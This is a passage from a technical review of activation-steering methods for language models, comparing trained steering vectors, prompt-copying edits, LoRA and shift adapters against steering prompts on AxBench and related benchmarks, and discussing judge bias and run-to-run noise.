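A wider set of tests gave results consistent with the exams. Yang and colleagues measured eleven side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge and mathematics and changes in bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and combined them into one score. On both Gemma 2 models, every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also had larger side effects. PrOSV was not among the 23 methods they tested, so its score is unknown.

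### The tuning that remains

Joint training requires a hyperparameter search for each model and layer rather than for each concept. For PrOSV on a Gemma model, Bao and colleagues searched 192 combinations for each training objective: four starting factors, four learning rates for the factor, two starting sizes and two learning rates for the direction, and three training lengths. For Qwen they also varied the batch size, which doubled the number of combinations.

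They judged the combinations on the same three concepts that Wu and colleagues used to tune RePS. The best settings differed between models. For preference-trained PrOSV, β was 4 on both Gemma models and 1 on Qwen, and the number of passes through the data ranged from 6 to 24. A new model will therefore probably need its own search.

After that, a new concept needs no search, but it still needs 72 training examples and a training run. PrOSV works less well with fewer examples. When trained by language modelling on only three, it scored 0.438 on ten concepts for Gemma-2-2B.

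Bao and colleagues estimate that the new method makes up for its extra search after about 55 vectors. They divide the additional tuning runs, up to 768, by the 14 factors that the old method tries for each vector. This estimate is probably too low, because a tuning run includes training a vector, which takes minutes, whereas trying a factor only means generating and rating ten answers. The true number could be several times higher, although a project with 500 concepts might still save work overall.

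PrOSV saves only a tiny amount of computation while the model runs. For a request of 20 tokens and an answer of 128, editing 4 tokens instead of 148 reduces the computation needed to add the vector by a factor of 37, but that computation was already less than a millionth of the model's total. A 100-token steering prompt adds much more to such a short request, accounting for about 84 per cent of the computation needed to read the steering prompt and request together. In long contexts, this share becomes negligible, as does the steering prompt's share of memory.

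Readers don't have to train vectors for the models and concepts in the paper, because Bao has released the finished ones on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name colored-dye.

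## Steering trained to copy what a prompt does inside the model

Like most of the earlier trained methods, PrOSV learns from example answers and uses the steering prompt only as a baseline. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) instead introduces prompt steering replacement (PSR), which trains an edit to change the model's activations as the prompt would, so that the prompt is no longer needed. The strongest version scores 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, while the published scores for the prompt are 0.731 and 1.075. It is surprising that a method trained to imitate the prompt outscores it, and how much the lead means depends on the reasons for it.

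### How a prompt changes the activations

A steering prompt also acts through the activations, because every later token can attend to it. To measure this effect, Heyman and Vandeputte run the model twice on the same request and answer, once with a steering prompt and once without. For each token and layer, the prompt's effect is

Δ = h(with the prompt) − h(without it)

They did this for three personality traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) on two Llama models and one Qwen model. The prompt changed some tokens a lot and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes every token by the same amount. In one example, a user complains that holidays have become too commercial, and the sycophantic model wholeheartedly agrees. The prompt's effect was strongest around sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have become more or less flattering.

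The effect also varies by layer. Layers that change many tokens alternate with layers that add almost nothing except on the first few tokens of the question. The total effect levels off around the last layer that makes a large contribution. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, Chen and colleagues, who designed the persona test, had found that a steering vector worked best at that layer or the next one.

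Zhu and Zhu prove that, for a single attention head, an edit to one existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a prompt. The head averages the values of earlier tokens, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the current token's query. A prompt adds new tokens to this average, and an edit can match the result because it changes both the existing token's key and its value. The proof assumes that the other activations stay fixed and that some edit can change how much attention the token gets without changing its value.

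The match is exact for one query and stays exact only under certain changes to that query. If queries have 128 numbers, a one-token prompt leaves at least 126 independent directions in which the query can change without breaking the match, while a 50-token prompt may leave only 77. Zhu and Zhu also found that longer prompts were generally harder to match in real attention computations. A single fixed edit will therefore probably copy a long steering prompt poorly, which is a reason to edit more layers or let the edit vary between tokens.

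### The PSR edit and its variants

PSR adds a learned direction w to the activations, as an ordinary steering vector does, but a small learned function λ sets the strength for each token:

h′ = h + α·λ(h)·w

The function λ takes the token's activation and returns one number, and α is the usual steering factor. Suppose w is (2, 0) and α is 1. If λ is 1.5 for a token at the end of a sentence and 0.1 for a token in the middle of a word, the edit adds (3, 0) to the first token's activation and (0.2, 0) to the second's. A constant vector would add (2, 0) to both.

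The names of the variants combine three choices:

- **S or A:** S edits a single layer, and A edits all layers, each with its own direction.
- **PSR or Const:** PSR varies the strength between tokens, and Const uses the same strength everywhere.
- **LL or MSE:** LL (log-likelihood) is the language-modelling objective, and MSE (mean squared error) trains the edit to match the prompted activations.

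A-PSR-MSE, the highest-scoring variant, therefore edits every layer, varies the steering strength from token to token, and is trained to copy the activations that prompting produces.

1. Take a request, a steering prompt and an example answer that contains the concept.
2. Run the model on all three and record the activations on the answer's tokens.
3. Run the model again without the steering prompt, but with the edit switched on.
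4. Adjust w and λ to lower the loss:

loss = average of ‖h′ − h(with the prompt)‖² over the answer's tokens and the layers compared

During training, α is a judge's score for how clearly the answer shows the concept, so λ only learns which tokens to steer. After training, the user chooses α.

### AxBench scores for the eight variants

The table gives steering scores on the two layer-20 lists of 500 concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte also reran the steering prompt and got slightly lower scores than the published ones.

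| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt, published | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Steering prompt, rerun | 0.720 | 1.054 |
| *One layer* | | |
| S-Const-LL | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| S-PSR-LL | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| S-Const-MSE | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| S-PSR-MSE | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| *All layers* | | |
| A-Const-LL | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| A-PSR-LL | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| A-Const-MSE | 0.783 | 1.053 |
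| A-PSR-MSE | 0.871 | 1.120 |

A-PSR-MSE scores 0.140 above the published prompt on the 2B model and 0.045 above it on the 9B model, closing 163 and 110 per cent of the gap between ReFT-r1 and the prompt. It beats the rerun prompt by 0.151 and 0.066. With a standard error of about 0.023, estimated as for HyperSteer, the lead on the 9B model is two to three standard errors, not counting the noise from training, so it is probably real but small.

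The paper calls both scores a new state of the art. On the 9B model, HyperSteer had already reached 1.091 on held-in concepts. FLAS, which came out the same month, scores 1.025 and 1.185, although its answers could be twice as long.

On the 9B model, the training objective affects the score most. Training the method to copy the prompted activations, instead of learning directly from the answers, raises the score by 0.23 to 0.30, depending on the variant. With the MSE objective, editing all layers adds another 0.15 to 0.22. Varying the steering strength from token to token adds 0.067 when the method edits all layers and nothing when it edits one.

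The AxBench results only partly support the paper's view that token-specific strength is a key ingredient. With the language-modelling objective, varying the strength by token lowers the all-layer score on the 2B model from 0.792 to 0.690.

S-Const-MSE is an ordinary steering vector. On the 9B model it scores 0.903, about the same as RePS (0.892), and it is trained without preference pairs. When the same kind of vector is trained with the language-modelling objective, it scores 0.633, almost the same as ReFT-r1 (0.630). A large part of the January 2025 gap on this model therefore came from how researchers trained the vector, not from the limits of a single direction.

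That doesn't hold on the 2B model, where S-Const-MSE scores only 0.311. Its answers stay on topic, with an average instruction rating of 1.782 out of 2, but the average concept rating is only 0.350. The layer's position may again be the reason, since layer 20 is about 77 per cent of the way through the 2B model but only 48 per cent through the 9B model. Editing all layers raises the score to 0.783.

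### How close the copy is

A good AxBench score does not show that an edit imitates the prompt well. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore compared the changes themselves, using

relative error = ‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(edit)‖ ÷ ‖Δ(prompt)‖

If the prompt moves an activation by (4, 0) and the edit moves it by (3, 0), the relative error is 0.25. Making no edit gives an error of 1, and moving the activation by (0, 4) is worse, with an error of 1.41.

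For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, A-PSR-MSE had the lowest error of the methods. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompted activations than were those produced by a differently worded prompt for the same trait. Single-layer edits had errors above 1 at the layer they changed, but these fell below 1 in later layers. The later layers seem to make the effect of a crude edit more like that of a prompt.

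A-Const-MSE also had a low error, even though it adds the same vector to every token within a layer. Later layers can apparently redistribute the effect, which helps explain why varying the strength improves results so little on AxBench.

The directions are hard to interpret. A-PSR-MSE and A-Const-MSE produce similar activations, but their vectors point in quite different directions because training adjusts all the layers together. The direction at layer 12, for example, may not show what the prompt does at that layer. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend studying one layer's part in the prompt's effect by replacing only that layer's contribution and leaving the prompt in place for the other layers.

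### Why the copy can outscore the prompt

The judge's ratings show that the copy behaves differently from the prompt. The ratings are averages over all answers, so their harmonic mean does not equal the steering score.

| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompt (rerun) | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 0.720 |
| 2B, A-PSR-MSE | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 0.871 |
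| 9B, prompt (rerun) | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.054 |
| 9B, A-PSR-MSE | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 | 1.120 |

The copy's responses include the concept more clearly but follow the request less closely. On the 2B model, its concept rating is 0.345 higher and its instruction rating is 0.333 lower. The steering score still rises, because a missing concept lowers it more than a loosely followed request does.

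One reason the concept is stronger with PSR is that every example answer in its training data contains the concept. Gemma-2-2B often leaves the concept out of its own answers under the steering prompt, but a stronger model wrote the examples to include it. The activations are therefore recorded while the model reads an answer in which the prompt has worked. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the edit would learn from the model's activations as it reads about driving across the bridge.

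The example answers alone don't explain the lead on the 9B model, because A-Const-LL and A-PSR-LL learn from the same answers without using the prompt's activations, and both score well below the prompt. On the 2B model, however, A-Const-LL beats the prompt by 0.061, so good examples may account for a fair part of the copy's lead of 0.140.

The other likely reason is that a user can raise the copy's steering factor above the strength used in training, while a prompt has only one strength. AxBench also selects the factor for each concept, which could have produced a small lead like the one on the 9B model.

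Yang and colleagues removed that advantage in their independent comparison by using one A-PSR factor for all concepts. They chose 2.0 for the 2B model and 2.5 for the 9B model. The judge scores used as α in training are at most 1, so A-PSR worked best when it exaggerated the prompt's effect.

With these factors, A-PSR raised the steering score over the unsteered model by 0.947 on the 2B model and 1.180 on the 9B model. The prompt raised it by 0.844 and 1.028. The baseline and the copy used the same steering prompts, so the copy did not have a better teacher than the prompt it had to beat. (How good those prompts are is a separate question.)

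With 50 concepts, the standard error of each difference is around 0.07, so the lead on the 2B model could be due to chance. But A-PSR leads on both models, as it does in the original results, so its lead probably doesn't come from selecting a factor for each concept. A-PSR also leads for requests in four other languages, though its lead on the 2B model shrinks to 0.020.

Expressing the concept more strongly again makes responses less relevant to the request. On the 2B model, A-PSR lowers the relevance rating by 0.484, compared with 0.111 for the prompt. On the 9B model, the drops are 0.198 and 0.038. Across the eleven side effects, A-PSR's scores fall by an average of 11 per cent of each measure's range on the 2B model and 12 per cent on the 9B model.

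To check whether the choice of weights for these side effects matters, Yang and colleagues also tried a million random sets. In more than 99.8 per cent of them, no method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt while doing less damage. When the weights were concentrated on a few side effects, the figure fell to 89 per cent on the 2B model and 92 per cent on the 9B model. So A-PSR beats the prompt on the steering score, which can rise when the concept gets stronger even if the answer gets somewhat worse in other ways.

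### Personality traits

The persona experiments test this kind of steering without using answers from a stronger model. For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined 20 training questions with five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The model answered each combination ten times, giving up to 2,000 training examples per trait. They then dropped answers that were incoherent or didn't follow the instruction.

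A steering method can usually get more of a trait by making the answers less coherent, so α was adjusted until the answers were about as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives the average trait score, from 0 to 100, at that level of coherence.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| A-PSR-MSE | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| A-Const-MSE | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
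| S-PSR-MSE | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| S-Const-MSE | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

A-PSR-MSE beats the prompt on all three models, but its leads on the two Llama models are only 1.0 and 0.7, which is practically a tie. On Qwen it leads by 12.3. The prompt works worst on Qwen, so a method that learns only from the prompt's successes has the most room to improve there. On AxBench, the lead is also larger on the 2B model, where the prompt is weaker.

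When the method edits one layer, varying the steering strength between tokens helps more here than on AxBench. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raises the trait score from 50.1 to 74.7. When the method edits all layers, a constant strength works about as well, though it seems easier to set too high.

Personality traits are relatively easy to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering vectors with prompts on several kinds of behaviour. For personality traits, the vectors averaged 90.8 and a prompted Llama model 87.9. For imitating public figures, the vectors scored 51.4 and the prompted model 89.1, perhaps because a vector can strengthen a tendency more easily than it can supply facts about a person. Success with sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that steering will work for more detailed roles.

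### Formatting rules, and steering on top of a prompt

The copy does less well on IFEval, which tests instructions that a script can check, such as answering in lower case or avoiding commas. An earlier study, *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025), had used steering vectors for such rules and found that they also helped when the instruction was already in the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte repeated the test with PSR, fixing α at 1 without searching for a factor. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that follow the rule, then a coherence score out of 100.

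| Model | Vectors of Stolfo and colleagues, rerun | A-PSR-MSE | A-PSR-LL | Prompt | Prompt and S-PSR-LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 29.0 / 86.5 | 48.8 / 87.7 | 69.0 / 85.4 | 72.5 / 84.6 | 89.8 / 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.1 / 88.8 | 61.2 / 91.2 | 68.7 / 90.6 | 66.8 / 88.6 | 83.2 / 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.8 / 89.8 | 54.1 / 85.7 | 61.1 / 84.1 | 61.8 / 81.5 | 85.5 / 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 / 96.1 | 71.3 / 95.1 | 71.9 / 82.3 | 85.7 / 94.8 | 93.1 / 94.6 |

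A-PSR-MSE performs worse than prompting on all four models. Its training loss barely fell for several kinds of rule, which suggests that one direction per layer can't reproduce what the prompt does inside the model. The language-modelling objective works better because it trains the steered model only to produce the right answer, without requiring it to match the prompt's internal effects.

Some of the instructions also specify a number, such as how many sections to write. PSR uses one edit for each type of instruction, so it can't adjust for the number requested. With these instructions excluded, A-PSR-LL scores higher than prompting on three of the four models, but it still trails on Gemma-2-9B, 78.1 to 85.4.

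Combining prompting and steering gives the best results. Adding S-PSR-LL to prompting raises accuracy by 7 to 24 percentage points and lowers coherence by 0.2 to 6 points. Mistral-7B has both the largest gain in accuracy and the largest loss of coherence. Adding other variants usually helps too, but on Gemma-2-9B, A-Const-LL lowers accuracy slightly, from 85.7 to 84.8.

For someone who only needs the model to follow a rule, combining the two methods is more useful than comparing them. The experiments don't show whether the combination would also raise AxBench scores. The answers might include the concept more often, but pushing towards it twice could also make them stray further from the request, as A-PSR does on its own.

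### What each new concept needs

On AxBench, PSR needs a steering prompt, 72 example answers and a training run for every concept. Choosing a separate factor for each concept also requires the usual search over 14 strengths, although the scores with one shared factor suggest that users can skip this search.

Yang and colleagues trained A-PSR for 15 passes with one example per update, or 1,080 updates for 72 examples. The edit is larger than a single steering vector. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the directions alone contain about 60,000 and 150,000 numbers, respectively. The edit is still far smaller than HyperSteer or FLAS.

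A-PSR loses its lead over the prompt when examples are scarce. With 24 examples per concept, half of them without the concept, it gained 0.628 on the 2B model and 0.914 on the 9B model. The prompt, which uses no examples, gained 0.785 and 1.062. These runs used the factors chosen with the full data, and different factors might have worked better with the smaller sets.

A developer also has to choose the variant, since MSE works best on AxBench and personality traits, and the language-modelling objective on formatting rules. Heyman and Vandeputte switched off a regularisation term for AxBench because it lowered scores there.

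The experiments test only one instruction at a time. A developer's system prompt often contains many, and the paper does not yet present PSR as a drop-in replacement for a system prompt.

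## How strong the LoRA baseline is when it is tuned again

Papers on steering often compare a new method with LoRA as well as with the steering prompt, because LoRA is the usual way to change a model's behaviour without much compute. But LoRA's score on Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.641 in January 2025 to 0.723 in May 2025 and 0.914 in November 2026, with the same language-modelling objective each time. Some of that rise comes from better training and some probably from a different test.

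### One adapter per concept

AxBench trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept, using only the 72 answers that contain it and discarding the other 72, which DiffMean needs for its contrast.

The original adapters changed only one weight matrix per layer, the one that combines the outputs of the attention heads, in four of the 2B model's 26 layers. Each adapter got 48 updates, from 24 passes through the data in batches of 36 examples. Stanford NLP also ran LoRA at a fixed strength, but picked the best of 14 strength factors for every steering vector on each concept.

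Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, scored 0.714 on the layer-20 list, against 0.641 for LoRA. This could mean LoRA had room to improve, but full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts, so its standard error is around 0.08 and the difference may be due to chance. The resources needed for full fine-tuning still limit this comparison, and in October 2026 Yang and colleagues also ran it on only 20 concepts.

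### From 0.641 to 0.723

Wu and colleagues retuned LoRA for the RePS paper, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained a much larger adapter for *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. The table lists the three versions on Gemma-2-2B. Rank is the width of LoRA's thin matrices A and B.

| | January 2025 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering score | 0.641 | 0.723 | 0.914 |
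| Rank | not listed | 4 | 8 |
| Layers adapted | 4 | 4 | all 26 |
| Learning rates tried | four, from 0.0003 to 0.001 | 0.04 and 0.08 | four, with 0.0006 chosen |
| Concepts used for tuning | 10 | 3 | the other 499, for each concept |
| Strength | fixed | random in training, then selected for each concept | fixed |
| Test instructions | Alpaca-Eval | Alpaca-Eval | two of the concept's own |
| Longest answer | 128 tokens | 128 tokens | 64 tokens |

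The scores from January and May 2025 are comparable, since the concepts, the judge, the source of the test instructions and the answer length all stayed the same. The gain of 0.082 is several standard errors. It takes LoRA from 59 to 96 per cent of the gap between ReFT-r1 and the prompt, which is practically a tie with prompting on this list. (RePS training raises LoRA further.)

Much of LoRA's gain probably comes from the new way of handling strength, and better settings may not be the main reason. Wu and colleagues trained LoRA at random strengths between 0.2 and 2, then picked the best of 14 strengths for each concept, an advantage the original LoRA didn't have. They did the same for LoReFT, which rose by a similar amount on this list, from 0.722 to 0.790.

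The two papers' learning rates are very different, but they aren't directly comparable because the original adapter had an extra scaling constant, LoRA's "alpha", set to 32, which increases the effect of each update. Wu and colleagues multiplied the adapter's output only by the steering factor.

### The shift adapter

Gröger and colleagues were mainly interested in what LoRA does to a model. For an input z, an adapter with the weight change ΔW adds ΔW·z. If μ is the average input, this splits into two parts:

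ΔW·z = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z − μ)

What an adapter adds can be split into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. Suppose it adds (3, 0) for one input, (2, 1) for another and (4, −1) for a third. The shared part is the average, (3, 0), and the varying parts are (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

Across 18 models and 17 question-answering and classification tasks, the shared part alone kept 85 per cent of LoRA's gain, and the rest alone kept 61 per cent. The shared part mattered more for traits such as answering in French or like a pirate, where removing it left only 33 per cent.

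If most of LoRA's effect is a constant push, it should be possible to train that push directly. A shift adapter does this with one learned vector b for each layer ℓ, which it adds to every token's activation:

h′ = h + b (with a separate b for each layer)

The shift adapter adds a steering vector at every layer, and the length of each vector sets the steering strength. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation, so its shift adapter has 59,904 trainable parameters. A rank-8 LoRA on all the linear matrices has about 10.4 million. Even a rank-4 LoRA on one attention matrix in each of four layers has about 70,000, slightly more than the shift adapter.

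A-Const-LL, from *Steer Like the LLM*, is almost the same method, and it scored 0.792 on the 2B model under the usual test conditions.

### The experiment on 500 concepts

Gröger and colleagues trained a shift adapter and a rank-8 LoRA for each of 500 AxBench concepts, three times with different random seeds. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers with AxBench's judge prompts. Each concept had two test instructions, so each method's score is based on about 3,000 answers.

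They tried six learning rates for the shift adapter and four for LoRA. For each concept, they chose the rate with the highest average steering score on the other 499, so a concept's own scores did not affect its rate. This rule is stricter than AxBench's factor selection. For each method, it gave every concept the same rate, 0.03 for the shift adapter and 0.0006 for LoRA. Neither was the highest or lowest rate tried, which is some evidence that the search covered the right range.

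| Method | Steering score | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Concepts scoring above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.914 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 446 |
| Shift adapter | 0.867 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 435 |
| Difference in means, every layer | 0.207 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 132 |
| Difference in means, layer 20 | 0.180 | 0.18 | 1.92 | 1.19 | 90 |

The shift adapter scores 0.047 below LoRA, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.021 to 0.072. Gröger and colleagues used a paired comparison. They subtracted one method's score from the other's for each of the 500 concepts and averaged the differences, so a concept that is hard for both methods adds little noise. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.013, compared with roughly 0.023 for the unpaired comparisons in earlier papers.

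LoRA also led in all three training runs, by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04, so its advantage is small but real. More tuning can't explain the lead, because the shift adapter was tuned over more learning rates. The outputs of the two methods express the concept about equally strongly, and most of LoRA's lead comes from following the instruction better. This makes some sense, since LoRA can adjust its edit to the request, while the shift adapter always adds the same vector.

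Gröger and colleagues also measured how much the wording of each answer overlapped with a reference answer that contained the concept. On this measure, whether LoRA or the shift adapter does better depends on the learning rate. At the learning rates selected using the judge's scores, LoRA increased overlap by 0.073 over the unsteered model, and the shift adapter increased it by 0.064. At a learning rate of 0.003, the shift adapter's gain was 0.090, while its steering score fell only from 0.867 to 0.851.

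Both methods score far higher than vectors computed from average activations. Adding such vectors at every layer scored 0.207 at the best strength and 0.017 at twice that strength, where the text became incoherent. The shift adapter has the same form as these vectors, so its 0.660 lead over them comes from training.

### Why 0.914 is not a leaderboard score

Gröger and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with AxBench's published ones. The 64-token limit probably lowers their scores, since longer answers tend to score higher, but the test instructions probably raise them. Each instruction came with a reference answer containing the concept, so it seems to be from that concept's own AxBench examples. If so, this test avoids the mismatch between training and test instructions that may hold trained methods back on AxBench.

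Two comparisons give a rough idea of how much the test affects scores. The difference in means at layer 20 scored 0.180, close to DiffMean's published 0.178, which suggests that the new test is not much easier for a weak method. But the shift adapter scored 0.075 more than A-Const-LL did under the usual conditions. If that whole difference comes from the test, LoRA's 0.914 would correspond to about 0.84 on the usual scale, still well above its score of May 2025. This is only a guess, because the two groups also trained their vectors differently.

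If the improvement is real, the most likely reason is that the new adapter changes far more of the model's layers and matrices, though nobody has varied their number separately on AxBench. Rank alone probably matters little. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared ranks 1, 4 and 8 on ten other steering tasks. Rank 8 stayed within two percentage points of rank 1 in all four comparisons, while rank 4 was best in three and worst in the fourth. Gröger and colleagues found that going from rank 1 to rank 64 changed average accuracy on their 17 tasks by only 0.003. The learning rate is not an obvious explanation either, because the original search of January 2025 had already included a rate of 0.0006.

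Gröger and colleagues did not score a steering prompt in this experiment. The closest they came was a vector computed from the effect of four example answers placed in the prompt. It scored 0.166, but that measures the vector, not prompting. The 0.183 gap between LoRA's 0.914 and the prompt's published 0.731 can't be taken as LoRA's lead, partly because the prompt might score differently on the new instructions and with shorter answers. Based on the rough estimate above, I think a well-trained LoRA beats the standard prompt on the 2B model, but this needs a direct test.

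### The weak LoRA scores on Gemma-2-9B

On the 9B model, retuning lowered LoRA's scores on the two lists from 0.602 and 0.580 in January 2025 to 0.578 and 0.549, even though Wu and colleagues now selected a strength for each concept. At layer 20, both versions score below ReFT-r1's 0.630. LoReFT's scores also fell on the 9B model, so the new settings seem to have suited the smaller model better.

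Wu and colleagues do not identify a cause, but they note that a wider search might help and that AxBench's training data may not suit LoRA. The search may have been too narrow. They tried only two learning rates on the 9B model, 0.04 and 0.08, and LoRA did best with the higher rate and the largest number of passes allowed. When the best settings are at the edge of the search range, better ones often lie outside it.

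Lower learning rates could also work better for LoRA. On the 27B model, Wu and colleagues had to lower LoRA's learning rates to get good results, and the best was 0.005, a sixteenth of the rate used at 9B. LoRA then reached 63 per cent of the prompt's score, compared with 54 per cent on the 9B model at layer 20. Too much else differed between the two models to prove that the lower rate caused the improvement.

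Searching the wrong range of learning rates can make a good method look bad. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) trained ten variants of LoRA on a small Gemma model for commonsense reasoning. All ten peaked at about 37 per cent accuracy when given a suitable learning rate, but one variant needed rates less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's.

The strongest reason to doubt LoRA's 9B score of 0.578 is that a single steering vector trained with the same data and objective scored 0.788 at layer 20. If LoRA can learn something close to adding a constant vector, as the work on shift adapters suggests, it should not score 0.21 lower than one. Poor settings or a poor choice of layers seem more likely than a basic limit of LoRA. Even so, better tuning might not be enough to match prompting, which scored 1.075. A-Const-LL, a close relative of the shift adapter, scored only 0.757 on the 9B model, and Gröger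 and colleagues ran their AxBench experiment only on the 2B model.

### What "matches LoRA" is worth

Matching LoRA on Gemma-2-9B shows very little progress, because ReFT-r1 had already done so at layer 20 in January 2025. For the same reason, it is less impressive that Jørgensen and Hansen's selected autoencoder features came close to the reference LoRA score. A method that matches a LoRA score of about 0.6 still scores more than 0.4 below the prompt.

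On the 2B model, whether A-Const-LL beats LoRA depends on which LoRA score it is compared with. *Steer Like the LLM* lists two baselines from earlier work, the original LoRA at 0.641 and the RePS-trained LoRA at 0.793. A-Const-LL easily beats the first but only ties with the second, and it would trail LoRA if the rough estimate of 0.84 for LoRA is right.

The claim means much more when the same researchers train both methods, search a similar range of settings for each and test them on the same instructions. Gröger and colleagues did this on their 17 tasks, choosing the learning rate separately for each model, method and task. The shift adapter averaged 0.746 and LoRA 0.745. In a similarly careful comparison on AxBench, LoRA came out slightly ahead. Using the 0.641 baseline instead would have shown a clear win for the shift adapter.

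## What happens when the judge, the concept labels or the quality bar changes

Most results so far, including the careful LoRA comparison by Gröger and colleagues, rely on AxBench's judge and concepts. A trained method that ties with the steering prompt under these conditions might lose or clearly win with a different judge or different concepts. Researchers have varied the judge, the labels and the quality rules, but mostly with simpler methods than the ones that rival the prompt.

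### One model writes the answers and rates them

OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini writes the steering prompts and most of the training answers, and then rates the results. If it gives higher ratings to text in its own style, a trained vector could outscore prompting even when human readers like both answers equally. For example, a vector trained on 72 of gpt-4o-mini's answers about the Golden Gate Bridge makes Gemma bring up the bridge, but it may also make Gemma use some of gpt-4o-mini's phrasing. A prompted Gemma model gets only its instruction from gpt-4o-mini and writes the answer in its own style. Sun and colleagues suspected that gpt-4o-mini favored its own style when HyperSteer did worse after training on Gemma's answers, but those answers may simply have been worse.

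Scores also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions, which *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reprints. The judge makes three separate ratings, and the instruction rating covers only whether the answer is on the same topic as the request, not whether it is informative. This rating can be generous. In one sample from Jørgensen and Hansen, a user wants names for a YouTube channel that helps students apply to graduate school, and the steered model offers names for a "dinosaur-themed YouTube channel", such as Jurassic Jigs. The judge gives the answer full marks for following the instruction and 1.5 overall.

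The judge can also be too strict about the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen print four answers that got 0 for the concept even though they seem related to it:

- For "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth.
- For "cavalry", it explained an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by adding one about a horse.
- For "spain", it wrote a code comment in Spanish.
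- In the last case, it worked out a restaurant tip by multiplying gold, silver and bronze medals.

A better concept rating would have changed the steering score of only one of them, the cavalry answer. It got 1 for each of the other two ratings, so it could have scored 1 instead of 0. The house and the tip also got 0 for fluency, and the Spanish code got 0 for following the instruction, so their scores would have stayed at 0. The judge seems more clearly mistaken on another of the paper's samples. With ornithology as the concept, the model described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" with thrushes for parents, and the judge still gave it 0 for the concept.

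Errors of this kind could favour the prompt. Turning up a direction inside the model often produces words associated with a concept, such as "horse" for cavalry, whereas a prompted model sees the label in its prompt and can repeat it. So the judge may help trained methods by scoring their style highly and hurt them by missing indirect references. These examples don't show which effect is larger.

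Jørgensen and Hansen also asked Danish bachelor students to rate steered answers. Some of the students' ratings tended to be higher than those of the judge, gpt-4o-mini, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured particular steering methods. The trial was small and they report no figures from it, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

### Noise between runs

Scores also vary between runs, which is a separate problem from bias. When Wu and colleagues repeated two RePS set-ups with three random seeds each, the best scores differed by up to 0.05.

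A difference of 0.05 would be enough to erase several of the leads over the prompt. But the repeated runs seem to have used only the three tuning concepts. If the noise is independent between concepts, it shrinks with the square root of their number, so over 500 concepts the same noise would come to

0.05 ÷ √(500 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.004

and over 100 concepts to about 0.009. This holds for methods that train a separate vector for each concept, such as RePS and PrOSV. HyperSteer and FLAS train one network for all concepts, so a lucky training run can raise every score at once, and adding concepts doesn't average that out.

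The standard prompt's scores on Gemma-2-9B roughly show how much results differ between research groups. The original score was 1.075, and two later groups got 1.079 and 1.054, a spread of 0.025. The leads of HyperSteer (0.016) and FLAS (0.022) on that model are smaller than this spread, but the 0.045 lead of the method that copies the prompt's activations is larger. The spread doesn't measure judge bias, because a judge that scores a certain style higher would do so in every run.

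### A second judge and 23 human raters

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) used a different judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, to test contrastive covariance steering (CCS), a new method that computes a steering vector without training.

Like DiffMean, CCS starts from average activations. Let μ be the average for one concept and m the mean of the averages for all concepts. The difference μ − m points towards the concept, but it can also contain accidental features of the example texts, such as their topic or length. CCS filters these out:

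A = S − r·(average S of the other concepts)

w = P·(μ − m)

The matrix S measures how far a concept's activations spread from m in each direction, and r sets how strongly the other concepts count. P keeps only the few directions in which A is largest, where this concept's activations spread a lot and those of the other concepts spread little. If μ − m is (2, 3) and the other concepts vary mainly in the second coordinate, CCS might keep only (2, 0).

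The prompt still wins on AxBench when Qwen is the judge. On Gemma-2-9B, a one-sentence prompt scores 1.03, CCS 0.84 and ordinary difference in means 0.48, averaged over 50 concepts. The prompt leads CCS by 0.19 on both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The true lead may be slightly larger, because Xenos and colleagues reported the score at whichever steering strength scored highest, and that score is partly luck.

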